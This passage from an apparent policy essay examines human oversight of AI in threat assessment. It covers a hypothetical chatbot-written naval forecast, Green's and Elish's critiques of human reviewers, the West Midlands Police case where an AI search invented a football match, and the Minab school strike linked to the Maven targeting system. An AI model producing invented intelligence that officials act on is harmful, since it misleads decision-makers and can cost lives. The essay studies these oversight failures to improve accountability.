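Once the high-risk rules apply, they will cover few threat forecasts. The Act excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even without that exclusion, a report on a foreign navy would probably fall outside the rules, because the sensitive uses the Act lists mostly concern decisions about individuals. The list includes police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, so Spain's VioGén should come under Article 14 if it meets the Act's definition of AI.

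### The Norland report under these rules

Suppose an American intelligence agency used a chatbot to produce the Norland report, which put the chance of a closure of the strait at 70 per cent, and sent it to the defence secretary. Directives 203, 206 and 505 would cover a good deal of it:

| What someone should check | Duty that applies | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the satellite image shows ships taking on fuel | Directive 206 requires an endnote leading to the image | Nobody has to open the image before the report goes out |
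| Whether the ships have another reason to be there, such as a mine-clearing exercise | Directive 203 requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives | If the chatbot and the analyst both miss the exercise, a reviewer may find it only afterwards |
| Whether AI wrote the draft | Directive 505 requires a label | Agencies can make exceptions, and "substantially influenced" has no definition |
| Whether the system really is "95 per cent accurate" | Directive 505 requires testing; Directive 203 requires a description of the method's quality | The secretary need not receive its past forecasts on similar questions |
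| Whether a second AI model's agreement means anything | Directive 206 encourages a statement on which sources corroborate each other | The statement is optional |

An analyst who carefully followed all these rules would produce a much better report. Just opening the sources cited in the endnotes would expose the chatbot's errors in using all three. But most of the rules cover how the author should write the report, and the author is the person most likely to have believed the chatbot.

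The duties also change as the forecast moves between offices. If planners feed the 70 per cent into a simulation of the strait, it becomes part of the simulation's data, and Instruction 5000.61 requires someone to validate it. If an aide types the same figure into a memo for the secretary, the instruction does not clearly apply, because it covers models that represent a system or process. A language model playing Norland's admiral clearly fits that description, but one that just answers "70 per cent" may not.

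The intelligence directives may not cover the aide's memo either, because they bind the intelligence agencies and the aide works in a policy office. None of the three directives clearly forbids the aide from leaving out the endnotes, the AI label and the word "likely". The memo, the last step before the decision, can therefore omit a caveat that ODNI required the analyst to include.

The directives may also leave out analysts at joint military commands. They use the National Security Act's definition of the intelligence community, which lists the intelligence branches of the armed services but does not mention joint commands such as Special Operations Command, where the analyst behind the Chinese ship report worked. The Pentagon may extend the same standards to those commands through its own instructions. If it does not, the analysts closest to military action have the fewest written duties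 to check a chatbot's output.

The largest gap in these American rules is that none requires the defence secretary to ask, before deciding, whether anyone has opened the original intelligence, or requires an official to confirm that someone has before ships sail. Macpherson's recommendation for business-critical models would be easy to copy. Advice to the secretary would name someone other than its author who had compared the main claims with their sources. In an emergency, the check could cover just one or two crucial claims, such as what the cargo manifest lists.

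## Whether naming a responsible person is enough

Putting a checker's name on a threat report makes it clear whom to blame if the report is wrong, but it prevents mistakes only if the checker has a realistic chance of finding them and the authority to hold the report back.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials were free to depart from a machine's advice, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. An agency can easily get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve".

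Green's main objection is that all these policies depend on people to spot a machine's mistakes, while most of the research he reviews suggests that they can't do so reliably. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. He counts the Allegheny County hotline workers, who often resisted faulty scores, as an exception. Agencies usually adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

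Requiring human review may do harm if the reviewers can't do the job, because it can make a poor system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a program's score for how likely a defendant was to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does change some, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to influence them.

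A case from Michigan supports him. The state's unemployment agency used a program to accuse people of fraud without any human involvement, and an audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44 per cent were wrong. Review seems to have helped a great deal, though the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. The state settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person every time. But if 44 per cent of accusations are wrong even after review, the agency needs a better program or should stop using one.

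Green would make an agency justify a system in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the use violates no basic right, that the system has passed rigorous tests, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on judgement about individual circumstances. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they can do the job, from experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff concerned. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does for surveillance technology.

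Legislators with security clearances could read the test results for a classified system, so secrecy need not prevent review. Rare threats are a harder problem, because invasions happen too rarely for any agency to show that a system predicts them well. Green's default in such cases is to let people decide alone, but that needs evidence too, since the NATO officials in Friedman's surveys would have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question. A fairer rule would have the agency compare how its officials perform with and without the system on the same cases, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

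### Blame on the nearest person

Green also worries that a reviewer gives everyone above them someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

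Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers. But blaming them need not reduce the officers' blame. If 24 matches in 25 are wrong, a detective has little excuse for arresting someone on a match alone, and a chief has little excuse for keeping the system without preventing such arrests.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

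One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instruments the operators relied on were misleading. Managers had also let a clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks because they did not want to shut down the reactor. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that much of the public blame fell only on them.

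Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a more recent case at sea. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an unreliable new navigation system to manual, unaware that this removed safeguards and allowed sailors to transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Although a captain is responsible for the ship, punishing one does not fix a poorly designed display.

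### What the reviewer is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for including a person in an automated decision: to correct errors, stop a failing system, explain decisions, respect the dignity of the people affected, take responsibility, show that someone has done something, slow the process down, protect jobs, and help users deal with the machine. Policymakers rarely say which of these they have in mind.

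The reason for naming a responsible person matters because each job requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand it but need not be able to change it, and someone who takes the blame only has to be present. If a law says that an official must approve the hypothetical Norland report, the official could reasonably take that as an instruction to re-examine the satellite image, to prepare an explanation for parliament or just to sign.

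In their view, holding a reviewer responsible may be legitimate if that person had the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. The captain of the USS John McCain had the power to choose manual mode but lacked crucial information about what it did. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly proposes that the law recognise how much each arrangement allows a person to do, so that it does not scapegoat people for failures outside their control.

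### The case for a named person

Unlike a program, a named person can testify, lose their job or explain a decision to a bereaved family. If nobody answers for a program's output, officials can treat a bad decision as a technical fault. Judge McMahon refused to let the American government do this with ChatGPT in the humanities grants case. Naming someone may also improve the checking, since people show less automation bias when they expect to answer for their decisions.

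Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees with Green that a person in the loop can give a false sense of security. But Kahn, who also worked on the aircraft identification experiments, argues that people can remain responsible without controlling every step. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot's manual says to stay out of the loop and monitor closely, because the computer sets the angle better than a person can. Kahn expects militaries to write rules assigning responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do when a ship runs aground, though the treatment of the USS John McCain's captain is an uncomfortable precedent.

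Kahn's stronger argument is that armed forces control how their people train and work, so they can create the conditions for good oversight. Crootof and colleagues describe American railway rules that show what this can involve. Designers must build automatic train controls that warn the operator early enough to act, explain what the system has done and why, and keep the operator from relying on it too much. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance, so that someone can later compare them with experience.

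An intelligence agency could copy that last rule with little effort. If it assumes that a reviewer can check a report's sources in 20 minutes, it could test this by planting errors in practice reports and counting how many the reviewer finds in that time. Green would welcome such a test. He and Kahn disagree more about who bears the burden of proof than about whether oversight can ever work. Green would keep a system out of use until the agency had shown that people can oversee it, while Kahn warns against adopting AI too slowly as well as too carelessly.

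### What happened to West Midlands Police

The consequences of the Maccabi Tel Aviv ban reached the head of the police force, which one would not expect from Elish's account. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, had twice wrongly told MPs that the invented West Ham match did not come from an AI search. On 14 January 2026, two days after he corrected the claim, the home secretary told the Commons that his statements had been misleading (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

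She also said she had lost confidence in Guildford, but she had no power to dismiss him. Campaign Against Antisemitism's *His Majesty’s Inspectorate of Constabulary publishes preliminary report into West Midlands Police* (2026) notes that only the elected police and crime commissioner, Simon Foster, could dismiss him. The Independent (2026) reports that Foster called it his "statutory duty" to hold the chief constable to account and planned to question him in public on 27 January. Guildford retired before then. Police Professional's *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct over Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that he blamed political and media pressure and offered no apology at the time, though he had apologised to MPs for the error about AI.

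The law had therefore made one person responsible for the force and another responsible for holding that person to account. Neither caught the false claims before they reached the safety advisory group. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Foster had seemed to put defending Guildford ahead of holding him to account until further disclosures made that defence untenable.

The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), set out the state of its investigation on 26 August 2026, the date of its letter to the committee. IOPC (2026) lists five people under investigation:

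| Person | What the IOPC is examining | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Guildford | Whether he failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the briefing of 24 October | Gross misconduct |
| Senior officer who led work on the briefing | Whether they failed to ensure that it was accurate and impartial | Gross misconduct |
| Staff member | Whether they took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings | Gross misconduct |
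| Two other senior officers | Their oversight of the operation or the briefing, and their balance towards Maccabi fans | Misconduct |

The IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence but had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. It says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, although the advisory group had imposed the ban eight days earlier. If the IOPC decides that Guildford has a case to answer, he could face a misconduct hearing even though he has retired. A finding of gross misconduct would probably bar him from working in policing again.

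This search for responsibility is broader than the Navy's after the collision, but the staff member still faces an allegation as serious as the chief constable's. Whether that is fair depends partly on facts not yet public, such as whether the staff member knew the search results were unreliable and had any say over the final text.

The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. The original use of Copilot was already unauthorised, so the new rule will help only if enforcement improves. Green's approval process would have had the same weakness, because someone making an unauthorised search would be unlikely to submit it for approval. A ban on AI also would not have stopped an assistant chief constable from wrongly telling MPs that the force had consulted local Jewish representatives and that they supported excluding the fans. The MPs asked the government to consider how much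 challenge advisory groups are equipped to provide, which addresses human errors as well as AI ones.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab, killing at least 123 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in total and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

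Bloomberg provided the main account of the causes, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises the causes as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Its headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has published no such finding and AI was one cause among several. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, the Maven targeting system had recommended the school site as a target.

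Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he also believed a human had made the final decision.

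All three statements could be true and still leave the cause unexplained. Suppose an old record listed the school as a military building. Maven could have recommended it without any fault in the software, and an officer who checked the recommendation against the same record would have found a match. A human would have made the final decision without anyone looking at a recent photograph. To assign responsibility fairly, investigators would need to find out who was supposed to update the record, whether Maven showed the date of its images, and how long the officer had to look at them.

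There was probably little time to review each target. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour of independent review would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon can afford that if it trains the reviewers in advance, but a commander without them must either strike fewer targets or accept weaker checks.

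The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that a related intelligence review was delayed. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to Newsweek. This is the opposite of the moral crumple zone, because the public does not know who approved the target or whether anyone has faced discipline.

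The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has nonetheless tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software could easily flag every target whose latest image is more than a few months old. But if it checks a target against the same outdated records, it will repeat the original mistake and make the evidence for the target look stronger.

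### Who could stop a bad decision

The conditions that Crootof and colleagues set for an individual reviewer can also be applied to everyone else involved in a threat analysis. In general terms, the answers look like this:

| Who | Information | Time | Power to stop the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Can usually open the sources | Hours or days, less in a crisis | Can withhold a report but not halt an operation |
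| Supervisor | Can ask for the sources but may read only the draft | Often minutes per report | Can block a report |
| Decision-maker | Usually a summary | Minutes to weeks | Full |
| Buyer | Test results, if it asked for them | Months before use | Can reject or withdraw the system |
| Supplier | Knows the design but may not see secret data | Months before release | Can fix or withhold the product |
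| Legislature | What agencies disclose | Months or years | Can cut funds or ban a use, but rarely in time for one decision |
| Independent auditor | Potentially everything, with legal access | Months, usually afterwards | Usually can only recommend |

The decision-maker often has the least direct knowledge of the evidence. An agency could partly address this by letting a second analyst hold a report for up to an hour to read its main sources. A commander who could not wait could override the hold but would have to record the reason. Delaying a real warning would occasionally result in deaths, so the agency should reserve the hold for reports that could lead to force or heavy spending.

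Analysts also prevent failures that nobody hears about. An article on AIhub extends Elish's idea by arguing that the people closest to a system correct its errors while the system gets the credit. If analysts quietly fix ten bad drafts a week, managers may conclude that the software is reliable and cut the number of analysts. Logging each correction would show managers how much the software depends on the analysts.

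The buyer's choices are less visible than an officer's but affect many more decisions. Suppose a display that hides the date of an image leads officers to approve one wrong target in 1,000. Over the 13,000 strikes of the Iran campaign, that would mean 13 wrong targets, perhaps approved by 13 different officers. Disciplining them would leave the display unchanged. The agency that bought the system could have required it to show the date, and it also decides how many reviewers to employ. The agency's control over these conditions is the best reason to accept Green's demand that institutions justify a system before using it, even if he underrates what well-supported reviewers can do.

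Suppliers know about weaknesses that a buyer may not find. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contracts often limit suppliers' liability and distance them from the harm their products cause, and it proposes shifting liability towards the people who design and supply AI. This shift would suit a defect such as a missing warning, but would suit a decision to strike less well because the supplier may not know which records the military has failed to update.

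Legislators and auditors usually get involved too late to change a decision. Cooke's inspectors had recordings of four police planning meetings and two advisory-group meetings, and spoke to the Dutch commanders, but their preliminary findings came ten weeks after the match. Legislators and auditors could do more by testing the named reviewers before a crisis, using practice reports with planted errors. If the reviewers found only five of 20 errors, the legislature could refuse to fund the system until the agency gave the reviewers more time, better access to the sources or fewer reports to check.
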